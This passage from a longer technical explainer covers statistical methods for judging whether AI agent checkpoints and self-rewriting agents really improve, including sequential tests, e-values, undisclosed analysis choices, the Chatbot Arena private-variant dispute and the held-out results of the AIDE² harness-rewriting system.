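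Training runs rarely follow a fixed schedule, which limits the use of both boundaries. Newer "alpha-spending" methods let a team check results at irregular times, as *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* explains, but the team must still estimate how much data it will eventually collect.

### Testing after every comparison

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for factory inspection during the Second World War. It compares two specific hypotheses and allows the results to be checked after every observation. For the invented team, the hypotheses could be that A2 beats A0 on 50% of tasks (no gain) or on 70% (a worthwhile gain), leaving out ties. The team accepts a 5% risk of declaring a gain that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one.

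1. The team starts with a score of 1.
2. After each win for A2, it multiplies the score by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. After each loss, it multiplies by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The result is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are with a 70% win rate than with a 50% one.
3. If the score reaches (1 − 0.20)/0.05 = 16, the team stops and declares a gain.
4. If the score falls to 0.20/(1 − 0.05) = 0.21, the team stops and declares no gain.

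To find the average length of the test, we can take the logarithm of the score, which turns the multiplications into additions. If the true win rate is 70%, each comparison adds an average of 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082 to the logarithm. The score ends at 16 about 80% of the time and at 0.21 about 20% of the time, so its logarithm ends at 0.8 × ln 16 + 0.2 × ln 0.21 = 1.91 on average. Dividing 1.91 by 0.082 gives about 23 comparisons. If there is no gain, the same calculation gives about 15. The true averages are slightly higher because the score usually overshoots the threshold. A test with a fixed number of comparisons and the same error rates needs 37, and counts 24 or more wins for A2 as a gain.

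The saving depends on choosing the right two hypotheses. If A2's true win rate is 60%, the score barely changes on average, and the test will declare a gain only about a third of the time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that clinical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test because it might never reach a decision when the truth lies between the hypotheses. The test always ends if the comparisons are independent, but the number of tasks it will need is unpredictable, which is a serious drawback if the benchmark has only 20.

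### E-values and betting

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no real gain. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), like much other recent work, explains e-values as the winnings from a bet.

A gambler starts with $1 and bets 40% of their current money on A2 beating A0 at each task. Each win multiplies the money by 1.4, and each loss by 0.6. If A2 is no better than A0, wins and losses are equally likely, so the gambler still has $1 on average after any number of tasks. If the gambler turns $1 into $20, either A2 is better or something unlikely has happened.

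Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game to at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always stopped at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, and the game would not be fair. The team can therefore check the e-value after every task and stop once it reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Nine straight wins are enough, since 1.4⁹ is 20.7. The 14 wins in 20 from the coin example give an e-value of only 5.2.

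These are the same multiplications as in Wald's test. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the two tests are equivalent if Wald's has no lower threshold. Unlike Wald's test, the e-value remains valid if the team stops for any reason, such as running out of money, and later decides to continue.

Repeated checking requires more data to detect a gain as reliably as a fixed test. According to *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026), the average number of comparisons needed is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth per comparison. With a true win rate of 70%, that is ln 20 / 0.082, or about 36. Half of all such evaluations would reach the threshold of 20 within 30 comparisons, but others would take much longer. If the team had to stop at 37 comparisons, it would detect the gain 64% of the time, against about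 80% for the fixed test. It would need just over 50 comparisons to reach 80%.

The size of the bet matters too. Staking 40% is ideal for a win rate of 70%, but if the true rate is below about 60%, the gambler's money shrinks over time. The team would then probably never detect the gain, however many tasks it ran. It can avoid this by splitting the first dollar among several gamblers who stake different fractions, then adding up their money. The total is still a valid e-value, but it grows more slowly than the best gambler's money.

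#### Confidence sequences

Betting can also produce an interval for the size of the gain. The team runs a separate bet against every possible win rate and keeps the rates against which the evidence has not reached 20. The rates kept at each check form an interval, and the series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. The chance that all of these intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at a single, planned look. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) develops such methods for many types of data, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field.

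For 14 wins in 20, one simple method that spreads the bets evenly over all win rates gives an interval from 37% to 92%, compared with about 50% to 90% for the ordinary interval. The first interval is wider because it allows for every check the team has made or might make later.

### One checkpoint or many?

If the team keeps adding tasks or repeats for A2, it is using all the data to test one hypothesis, that A2 is no better than A0. Any of the three methods will control the error.

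If the team instead tests A1, then A2, then A3, each test has a different hypothesis. An e-value for A2 accounts for all the looks at A2, but not for the chance that another checkpoint passed by luck. Ten equally good checkpoints, each tested at the 5% level on separate tasks, would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The team therefore needs to limit the error across all the tests, and the right limit depends on which of two claims it wants to make.

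To test whether any checkpoint improved, the team can average the checkpoints' e-values. The average is itself an e-value, even if all the checkpoints attempted the same tasks and their results are therefore strongly related. If it reaches 20, the team can conclude that training improved at least one checkpoint. Multiplying the e-values builds up evidence faster when many checkpoints improve slightly, but the team can do this only if each checkpoint was tested on fresh data. Ordinary p-values are harder to combine because related results require special corrections.

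A claim that a particular checkpoint improved must rest on that checkpoint's own evidence, and the threshold rises in proportion to the number of checkpoints. With ten checkpoints, the e-value must reach 200.

Suppose three of ten checkpoints have e-values of 80 and the other seven have 0.5. The average is 24, which is good evidence that training produced an improvement at one or more checkpoints. But none of the three reaches 200, so the team can't say which of them improved. If instead one checkpoint had an e-value of 250 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 25, and the team could claim both that training produced an improvement and that this checkpoint improved.

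Raising the threshold from 20 to 200 increases the average number of comparisons needed per checkpoint from 36 to 64, assuming a 70% win rate. With a hundred checkpoints, the threshold is 2,000 and the average is 92 per checkpoint. The number of comparisons grows slowly because successive wins multiply the evidence.

A team that doesn't know how many checkpoints it will save can divide its 5% error rate unequally. It might give the first checkpoint half of the total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the kth 1/(k(k + 1)). These fractions never add up to more than one. The thresholds are then 40, 120, 240 and so on, reaching 2,200 for the tenth, so promising checkpoints late in training must pass the strictest tests.

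### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Agents that rewrite themselves have to make this decision over and over. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites its own code only after proving mathematically that the change will help. No one can write such proofs for a language model whose quality shows up only in noisy test scores. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test:

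1. The system proposes changes, tries them out on development data and picks one.
2. It freezes the chosen version, the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It sets aside part of a total error budget, such as 5%, before it sees any of the new results. It never gets this part back, even if the test fails.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh data. One option is an e-value, which has to reach 1 divided by the error rate set aside for this attempt.
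5. If the change passes, the new version becomes the current one. Otherwise, the old version stays.

The probability of ever accepting a change that doesn't help is then at most 5%, however many changes the system tries. This guarantee holds only if the system cannot alter the scoring, the test or the record of the error budget. The system may still find no improvements.

In simulations, the test prevented mistakes but required many more comparisons. One experiment simulated 2,000 histories of 40 proposals each, in which a program adjusted how finely it divided an area to estimate the area's size. Accepting every change that looked better on eight samples led to at least one mistake in 76.5% of histories. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no mistakes and ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but used nearly nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule, which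 tested every change at the 5% level with no overall budget, also made no mistakes and used fewer comparisons than the machine.

A second set of simulations showed the drawback of the overall budget more clearly. The machine accepted a useless or harmful change in at most 0.2% of histories, compared with 3% to 4% for the simpler rule. But it rejected more real improvements and finished with lower scores in all four settings. Almost all the mistakes it avoided were accepting changes with no effect, which does little damage. By the tenth attempt, a change that won 55% of comparisons had less than a 5% chance of passing, even with 512 comparisons. No test with the same error rate and number of comparisons could have raised that chance above 15%.

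Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real image classifier. The first change, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 points in 25,000 comparisons and passed. The next proposal had gained 0.4 points on the development data, but it won 401 of the new comparisons and lost 405, so it was not adopted. These tests used a fixed number of comparisons, not an e-value. Two attempts show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to estimate how often it would make mistakes over a long series of changes.

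Wu and colleagues require a fresh pair of training runs for each comparison when certifying a training procedure instead of a checkpoint. The latest version of the paper no longer counts two earlier experiments as certified improvements. In one of them, on the standard small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the average gain over 30 pairs of runs was 2.2 points, but the lower bound on the gain was −66 points. Calculating this kind of bound requires few assumptions beyond scores lying between 0 and 100, so it takes a lot of data to get a useful one.

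Wu and colleagues prove that, for comparisons with two possible outcomes, an agent following these rules will accept only a finite number of changes if it gets a limited amount of new evidence for each one. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the costs of verification and evaluation limit how far an agent can reliably improve its own harness.

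### Other anytime-valid tests in 2026

Several groups have since evaluated language models with tests that remain valid each time the results are checked. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, updates an e-value after each question and uses the results to choose the next one. Most of the work, however, is on deciding which changes a self-improving agent should keep.

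*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses a separate language model to rewrite the instructions that small language models follow, and a betting test to accept or reject each rewrite. The test bets half of the gambler's money on each question that only one version gets right, and accepts the rewrite if the e-value reaches 20. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful line that a rewrite could remove. Accepting every rewrite that scored better on 40 questions produced about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% did not improve performance on fresh questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful line.

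But a paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well in that experiment, which suggests that most of the benefit came from requiring significant evidence at all. The betting test's advantage was that it could stop early, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the rule that accepted every better score. When the harmful line was milder, the betting test missed part of the available gain, raising accuracy by 14 points while accepting every better score raised it by 18.

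Shawn states that the 5% limit applies to each rewrite separately, not to a whole run. Hu and Tang add that it holds only for a single rewrite that is chosen beforehand and tested on fresh questions. The limit is no longer guaranteed if a system first picks the best of several rewrites or uses the same questions in every round. Hu and Tang also could not reproduce Shawn's finding that accepting every better score makes agents worse when no real improvement is available. The effect appeared in their exploratory runs but not in the study whose hypotheses they had fixed in advance.

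*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first of these problems with BranchCert, a method that tests a whole batch of candidates at one error level. In the main experiment, a language model proposed eight new versions of its instructions in each round. The team had already scored all eight and the current version on 3,000 questions, giving 27,000 scores. BranchCert looked up these scores one at a time and stopped once it could identify a version that was good enough or conclude that none was. It needed 19.4% of the scores on average and made no mistakes in 384 replays. In 41 of the 48 rounds, no version was good enough.

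Part of the saving comes from comparing all eight candidates with a single set of scores for the current version, and part from using scores from earlier rounds to predict the new ones. BranchCert has to process the questions in random order. With a fixed order on a set of public benchmark results, 20.8% of its decisions were wrong. If a benchmark lists its tasks by subject or difficulty, the first few are not a fair sample of the rest, so a team that stops partway through can draw the wrong conclusion.

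*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a larger agent around a version of the Statistical Gödel Machine's test, but leaves that test out of the live experiments on software problems because it takes too long. In single runs on 52 problems, the other parts of the system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Even if the improved agent had still solved every problem the original did, four or five wins would give an e-value of only 3.8 or 5.4 with the 40% bet.

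### What a small set of tasks allows

The betting examples so far count only wins and losses, so they test whether A2 wins more often than it loses. An agent could win narrowly on most tasks but fail badly on the rest, and still have a lower average score. To test the average gain, the team can score tasks from 0 to 1 and multiply the evidence after each task by 1 plus the stake times the score difference. With a stake of 0.5, a gain of 0.1 on a task would multiply the evidence by 1.05.

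In the earlier worked example, each checkpoint attempted 20 tasks three times. If the true average gain is 8 points, the best possible stake raises the logarithm of the e-value by about 0.037 per task. After 20 tasks, the e-value would typically be about 2. An e-value of 20 would take about 80 tasks on average, roughly as many as a fixed one-sided test needs for 80% power. Anytime-valid methods let a team stop early when the gain is large, but they can't make up for a benchmark that is too small to detect a modest one.

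These calculations also assume that every task provides new information. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read financial charts, handles related questions by betting once on the average of each group. A cautious team would likewise place one bet on the average of AIRS-Bench's four molecule tasks, so it would have fewer bets than tasks.

Once the team has used every task, it can draw tasks at random from the same set and run both agents on them again. Each new pair of runs is a valid bet on the average gain over those tasks, so the e-value can grow for as long as the team can pay for runs. However large the e-value becomes, the conclusion won't extend to other tasks.

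The team can also use the same held-out tasks for several checkpoints, provided that the results for one don't influence the next. If the team changes its training after seeing A1's held-out scores, A2 may suit those tasks better for that reason alone. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that reusing test questions to tune a system changes what its score measures. New runs would then correctly show that A2 does better on the old tasks, but only new tasks could show whether the improvement transfers.

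## How much can undisclosed choices in the analysis explain?

The error rates of the tests in the previous section hold only if the team decides what to measure and how before seeing the results. If it decides afterwards, even a single honest analysis can produce false positives much more than 5% of the time. With 20 held-out tasks, choosing the most favourable of two dozen reasonable analyses would add roughly 4 to 6 points to a measured gain. Undisclosed choices could therefore explain the invented team's whole 5-point gain, but not a gain of 30 points.

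### How a single honest analysis can mislead

Suppose ten of the team's 20 held-out tasks come from machine learning and ten from other sciences. The team plots the scores before running any statistical tests. If A2 looks better everywhere, the team will test the average gain over all 20 tasks and describe a general research skill. If A2 looks better only on the science tasks, the team will test those and report transfer to new fields. If A2 looks better only on the machine-learning tasks, the team will test those and report transfer to new problems in a familiar field.

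Each of these analyses is sensible, and the team runs only one. But if A2 and A0 are equally good, at least one of the three tests would show a significant difference, in either direction, about 11% of the time. In those cases, a team that chooses its test by looking for the clearest pattern in its plot will choose one that gives a significant result.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish choosing an analysis in light of the data from fishing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. They think fishing is uncommon among scientists but the first practice is normal. A p-value depends on results that chance could have produced but did not, so it also depends on how the researcher would have analysed other data. Researchers who ran only one test often believe they have no multiple comparisons problem, because they never saw the analyses they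 would have run on different data.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A paper on fertility and voting, published in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Both papers reported significant effects. A pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted Beall and Tracy's theory. They replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier work. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones.

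### Four choices and a 61% error rate

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how often a few flexible choices produce false positives. For each set of choices, they simulated 15,000 experiments with 20 people per group and no real effect, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level.

| Choice left open | False-positive rate |
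|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also did this with real people. They wrote in their short report that 20 students were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, after listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after another song (p = 0.04). In the full report, they added that they had tested 34 students, used a third song, checked the results after about every ten students, and collected a dozen measures. They had adjusted the comparison for one of these measures, the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

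The 61% is a worst case because it assumes a researcher who tries every combination and reports any success. Someone who runs a single analysis after looking at the data will have a false-positive rate between 5% and 61%, depending on how much the results influence the choices. A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, since the four choices together still gave a false-positive rate of 21.5% at the 1% level.

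### The choices in evaluating a research agent

An evaluation of a research agent leaves at least as much open:

| Choice | Some reasonable options |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks and tasks | Every benchmark the team ran, or those closest to the claim; all tasks, or only those the starting agent can complete |
| Limits | 12 or 24 hours per task; equal time or equal cost for both agents |
| Metric | Average score, share of tasks won, or share of runs above a threshold |
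| Normalization | Raw scores, progress from a starting solution, or distance to the best published result |
| Judge and rubric | Hidden test data, one model as judge, or a panel; a strict or a lenient rubric |
| Baseline | The starting agent with its original instructions, or with instructions tuned as carefully as the new agent's |
| Crashed runs | Count them as zero, exclude them, or run them again |
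| Checkpoints shown | The last one, the best on the selection benchmark, or all of them |
| "Out of distribution" | A new subject, a new type of data, or a new task format |

Some undisclosed choices can reverse a result. Suppose A0 finishes half of its runs and averages 44 points on those, while A2 finishes 70% and averages 40. If the team counts crashed runs as zero, A0 averages 22 and A2 averages 28, a gain of 6 points. If it excludes them, A2 is 4 points worse. Both analyses are reasonable, because counting crashes measures how useful the agent is overall, while excluding them measures the quality of its finished work.

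Normalization can change the size of a gain. In AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues set the bottom of the scale at the weakest valid solution and the top at the best published result. Suppose the best published accuracy on a task is 90%, A0 reaches 60% and A2 reaches 70%. On a linear scale from 0 to 100, the gain is 25 points if the weakest solution reaches 50%, but 12.5 points if the team also tests an agent that reaches 10%. Lupidi and colleagues report the rate of valid submissions, the normalized score and a rating from head-to-head comparisons, so readers can see whether the three agree. They also built about 100 tasks and kept 20 to make the benchmark manageable and accurate. Dropping tasks is harmless if the agents' scores play no part in the choice.

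The choice of judge matters most when a similar judge guided the training. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows that the error in the held-out gain equals the increase in the training judge's bias multiplied by how much the held-out judge shares that bias. For example, if training made the agent's reports longer and this alone raised the training judge's scores by 6 points, a held-out judge with half as strong a preference for length would overstate the gain by 3 points. A judge that uses another company's model can still share the bias.

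### Counting the possible analyses

Suppose the team keeps its tasks fixed and leaves only four choices open. It can count crashed runs as zero, exclude them, or rerun them. It can take scores after 12 or 24 hours, use raw or normalized scores, and summarize the gains by their mean or median. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible analyses.

If these were 24 independent tests of two equally good agents, at least one would give a false positive 71% of the time. But they use nearly the same runs, so luck that raises one result raises most of the others. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.8, the chance of at least one false positive falls to 24%, about the same as for five independent tests. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 16%. Choices that bring in different tasks raise the error rate more per analysis, because the results are less correlated. The machine-learning and science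 tasks in the first example share no runs, so just three analyses more than doubled the error rate.

The winner's-curse formula for checkpoints also gives the amount by which choosing the best of several analyses is likely to exaggerate the gain, provided they all measure it in the same units. For the best of 24 analyses whose results have a correlation of 0.8, the exaggeration is 1.95 × √(1 − 0.8), or 0.87 standard errors. In the earlier example with 20 tasks, that is 3.9 points with ten repeats and 5.6 points with three.

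A team can correct for the number of checkpoints it tried because it can count them. Simmons and colleagues reject the same correction for flexible analysis, because nobody can say how many analyses a researcher would have considered, and deciding how to count them would add another flexible choice.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented dispute over undisclosed choices in AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants and published only one variant's score. Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing Llama 4. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors worked at Cohere,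 which enters its own models on the site.

To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling the organizers. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. In simulations, submitting more variants raised the best score further. The paper reports inconsistent gains, about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 for ten in another.

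LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its rules on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It notes that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap. It also objects that the simulated gains depend on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. In its own simulation, the exaggeration was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

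Under the winner's-curse formula, much of the disagreement about chance comes from different estimates of the noise in each score. An exaggeration of 11 points for the best of 50 equally good variants implies a standard error of about 5 points per score. The two Cohere copies had error margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore score about 10 points too high with LMArena's standard error, and more than 20 with the one from Cohere's experiment. New votes after the release reduce the exaggeration, which roughly halves once the released model has twice as many votes.

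Variants can also differ in real quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note of LMArena's objections, argues that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job. That is right for someone who wants to use the model. But when companies are compared, one that tried 27 variants has an advantage over one that submitted a single model, because it used the leaderboard to choose its best variant. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way.

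Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once. LMArena instead promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The new votes deal with chance, but the other scores stay hidden. The software developer Simon Willison objected to an earlier reply from LMArena because the hidden scores would help people judge how well each company is doing. Readers can correct a score if they know it is the best of 27, but they have no reason to if they see only that score.

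### What published studies disclose

Papers on AI agents often leave out details that readers need. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a single auditor scored well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. None of the eight reports what its runs cost or fully specifies the software environment.

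Chen and colleagues carried out a larger audit of 114 studies of systems that improve themselves. They searched arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants up to 17 October 2026, and kept every study that ran such a system and evaluated the result. In 90 of the studies, the researchers describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Of these 90:

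- 81 report some evaluation beyond the tasks that guided the improvement, but only 54 use tasks that played no part in any selection.
- 14 also used their evaluation tasks to select something, such as a checkpoint, and another eight do not explain how the two sets of tasks were related.
- 78 compare the system with a baseline, but only 33 give the baseline the same budget.
- 46 give a measure of uncertainty for their main result.
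- 20 repeat the whole improvement process at least twice and evaluate the outcomes independently.

These counts depend on choices too. An AI assistant did most of the coding. When a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, the two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries. Chen and colleagues used these disagreements to clarify their rules and recoded all the studies on the affected items, again with the assistant. A third reader then settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person on 174 of them. The sample, which shrank to 29 studies after a later exclusion, still looks worse than the others:

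| Finding | Human-checked sample (29 studies) | Other studies (85) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tasks played no part in selection | 41% | 64% |
| Main result relies at least partly on scores that guided the improvement | 45% | 28% |
| At least two independently evaluated reruns | 14% | 25% |
| Presented scope is broader than the tested scope | 55% | 19% |

The human-checked figures are more trustworthy, but they come from only 29 studies, so their margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for the 41% figure is 26% to 59%. The audit also records only what studies report. A team may have made a check without mentioning it, and a result may be correct even if the check was never made.

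### Deciding in advance

Preregistration means fixing the analysis in a dated plan before collecting the data. For a research agent, the plan would specify every choice in the table above, as well as the number of repeats and training runs. The team has to write it before running the agent on any held-out task, because even a small pilot could reveal which choices are favourable.

Hu and Tang show how a plan made in advance helps readers see which choices came later. They fixed their hypotheses before the main study of self-rewriting instructions, archived the analysis script when 16 of 336 runs had finished, and listed where they departed from the plan. In a later experiment, they tested whether a larger selection set would bring a system's reported score closer to its held-out score. The four planned seeds gave p-values of 0.12 and 0.69 on two tasks. Hu and Tang then added four more seeds,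 and after seeing all the results they chose a one-sided test and a way to combine the two batches. The combined p-values were 0.010 and 0.033. Without the plan, a reader would have seen two significant results. Hu and Tang report both stages and call the combined p-values exploratory.

Gelman and Loken are less enthusiastic about preregistration for their own work. They often study public data on elections and the economy that they already know well, and their best hypotheses came from looking at the data. Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest exploring freely first and then repeating the experiment under a fixed plan. They describe a group of psychologists who did this after finding a large, statistically significant link between political attitudes and visual judgment. The second experiment had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the size first measured, but gave a p-value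 of 0.59.

This two-stage approach suits teams that study research agents because they can always pay for new runs. However, confirming a transfer gain also takes new tasks, which are harder to get.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

A team that has already seen its results can run a multiverse analysis, which reports the result of every reasonable combination of choices. In a simple example, METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that range is more informative than any single figure within it.

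Agreement between the analyses shows that the choices did not create the result, but it does not rule out luck in the runs. With the correlation of 0.8 used above, two equally good agents would show a gain in all 24 analyses about one time in six, so the 24 results do not count as 24 pieces of evidence. Gelman and Loken recommend analysing all the relevant comparisons together, if possible in a multilevel model, which pulls the noisier estimates towards the average.

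Simmons and colleagues propose a less demanding rule, that researchers disclose their choices. They would list every measure and condition, report results with and without any exclusions or adjustments, and state how they decided when to stop collecting data. Simmons and colleagues also suggest adding the word "only", as in "we tested the agent on only these three benchmarks", which would be false if the team had left out a fourth. They do not think publishing the data is enough, because few readers will reanalyse it and a team that hides a condition can leave it out of the data too.

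### Protecting the test set

Another approach limits what a team can learn from the held-out tasks. An outside group can keep the tasks secret and run the evaluation itself, or release scores through a filter. The reusable holdout, a method from 2015, compares the team's score on its own data with its score on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, it returns only the score the team already had; otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. A related method, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

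Both methods give up some precision, which matters little on a test with thousands of questions. On 20 research tasks, the noise or the margin would have to be at least several points to hide the luck of a single evaluation, and that would also hide most transfer gains.

Heavy reuse of a test set often seems to cause less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. As evidence, Chen and colleagues cite Recht and colleagues (2019), who studied ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers, and Roelofs and colleagues (2019), who studied Kaggle contests. The theory allows for a researcher who uses every score to exploit quirks of the test set, whereas most researchers submit fairly similar models and try ideas that they expect to work elsewhere.

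This evidence is reassuring about large test sets but applies only weakly to small ones. On 10,000 questions, a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the best of a hundred equally good models would score only about 1 point too high even if their errors were independent. On 20 research tasks with ten repeats, the best would score about 11 points too high. Hu and Tang's loops likewise overstated their scores far more with 16 reused questions than with 256. Similar agents share much of their error, which lowers both estimates, but not enough to make a 20-task benchmark as safe to reuse as ImageNet. The studies also cover only the reuse of test data, not how a team treats crashed runs or prompts its baseline.

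### Weak evidence and false claims

Flexible analysis weakens the evidence for a claim but does not make the claim false. Gelman and Loken state that the theories they criticize may be right, but that the published results support them less strongly than the p-values suggest. Similarly, if a team chose its benchmark subset after seeing the scores, its agent may well have gained research skill, but the team should treat the result as a hypothesis to test in the next evaluation.

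Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to researchers who want to report what they found, not only what they expected, but say that these researchers then have to give up the p-value. Readers have to weigh the measured difference against how plausible such an effect was beforehand and how noisy the measurement is. This is easier for research agents than for clothing and fertility, because training on research tasks is a plausible way to improve at research. Some transfer is likely, and the uncertainty is mostly about how much.

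The size of the gain therefore matters more than its p-value. When Yu and colleagues trained two models to do machine-learning engineering, success rates on new tasks of familiar kinds rose by 28 and 34 percentage points, several times what choosing among 24 similar analyses could add. If the gain is 5 points on a dozen tasks, readers can't tell whether it came from a favourable choice of analysis unless the team wrote its plan beforehand or reports a full set of alternative analyses.

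## Do the gains of agents that rewrite their own code transfer?

AIDE², in which one agent repeatedly rewrites another agent's harness, is the best-documented case. Its final agent beat the starting agent on all four held-out benchmarks, on one of them by a margin far too large to be noise. But every held-out score comes from a single run of the rewriting process, and studies of similar systems found that improvements on the tasks a system practised on often disappeared on other tasks.

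### The eight-day run

Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², built it as two nested loops. One step of the outer loop works like this:

1. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier agents and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far.
2. The rewritten agent attempts every task in the selection benchmark, which covers machine-learning engineering, contest-style algorithm problems and the design of harnesses. On each task it edits code, sees a public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed number of dollars.
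3. The agent submits one solution per task, and the system scores the solutions on hidden data. The average score, over several repeats of each task, is the agent's grade.
4. If the grade is the highest so far, the rewritten agent becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the system rejects it.

The outer agent was a commercial research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents it rewrote ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash.

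The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Hiding the grading data helped somewhat, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the best agent on the public scores. But the system used the grade to choose among the rewrites, so the winner's curse inflates the final 0.778.

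Srikanth and colleagues treat the seven acceptances as evidence of a sustained trend. They also ran the process twice more, with two and four rewrites accepted. These counts are weak evidence, because a rule that keeps the best score so far will accept some rewrites by luck. If all 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only through independent noise, the second agent would have a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the third 1/3, and so on down to 1/100 for the last. The expected number of accepted rewrites would then be 4.2, and the three real runs averaged 4.3.

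The timing of the records in the main run is more encouraging, since five of the seven came after step 20. Luck alone would produce only about 1.5 of its expected 4.2 records that late. Lucky records mostly come early, when there are few scores to beat.

### Scores on the held-out benchmarks

ALE-Bench consists of open-ended optimization problems from programming contests. MLE-Bench consists of Kaggle data-science contests, scored by the agent's percentile. In FML-Bench, the agent tries to improve real research code on topics such as privacy and robustness. For WeatherBench 2, the agent rewrites the core of a physics-based weather model to improve its forecasts. The table shows each agent's average score plus or minus one standard error.

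| Benchmark | Tasks × repeats | Starting agent | Step-47 agent | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 10 × 10 | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (%) | 18 × 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

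To compare two agents, we can divide the difference between their scores by the combined standard error, which is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On ALE-Bench, the final agent leads the starting agent by 254 points and the combined standard error is 34, so the lead is 7.4 standard errors.

| Final agent's lead, in combined standard errors | Over the starting agent | Over the human-built agent | Over the step-47 agent |
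|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 7.4 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| MLE-Bench | 3.5 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| FML-Bench | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | −0.9 |

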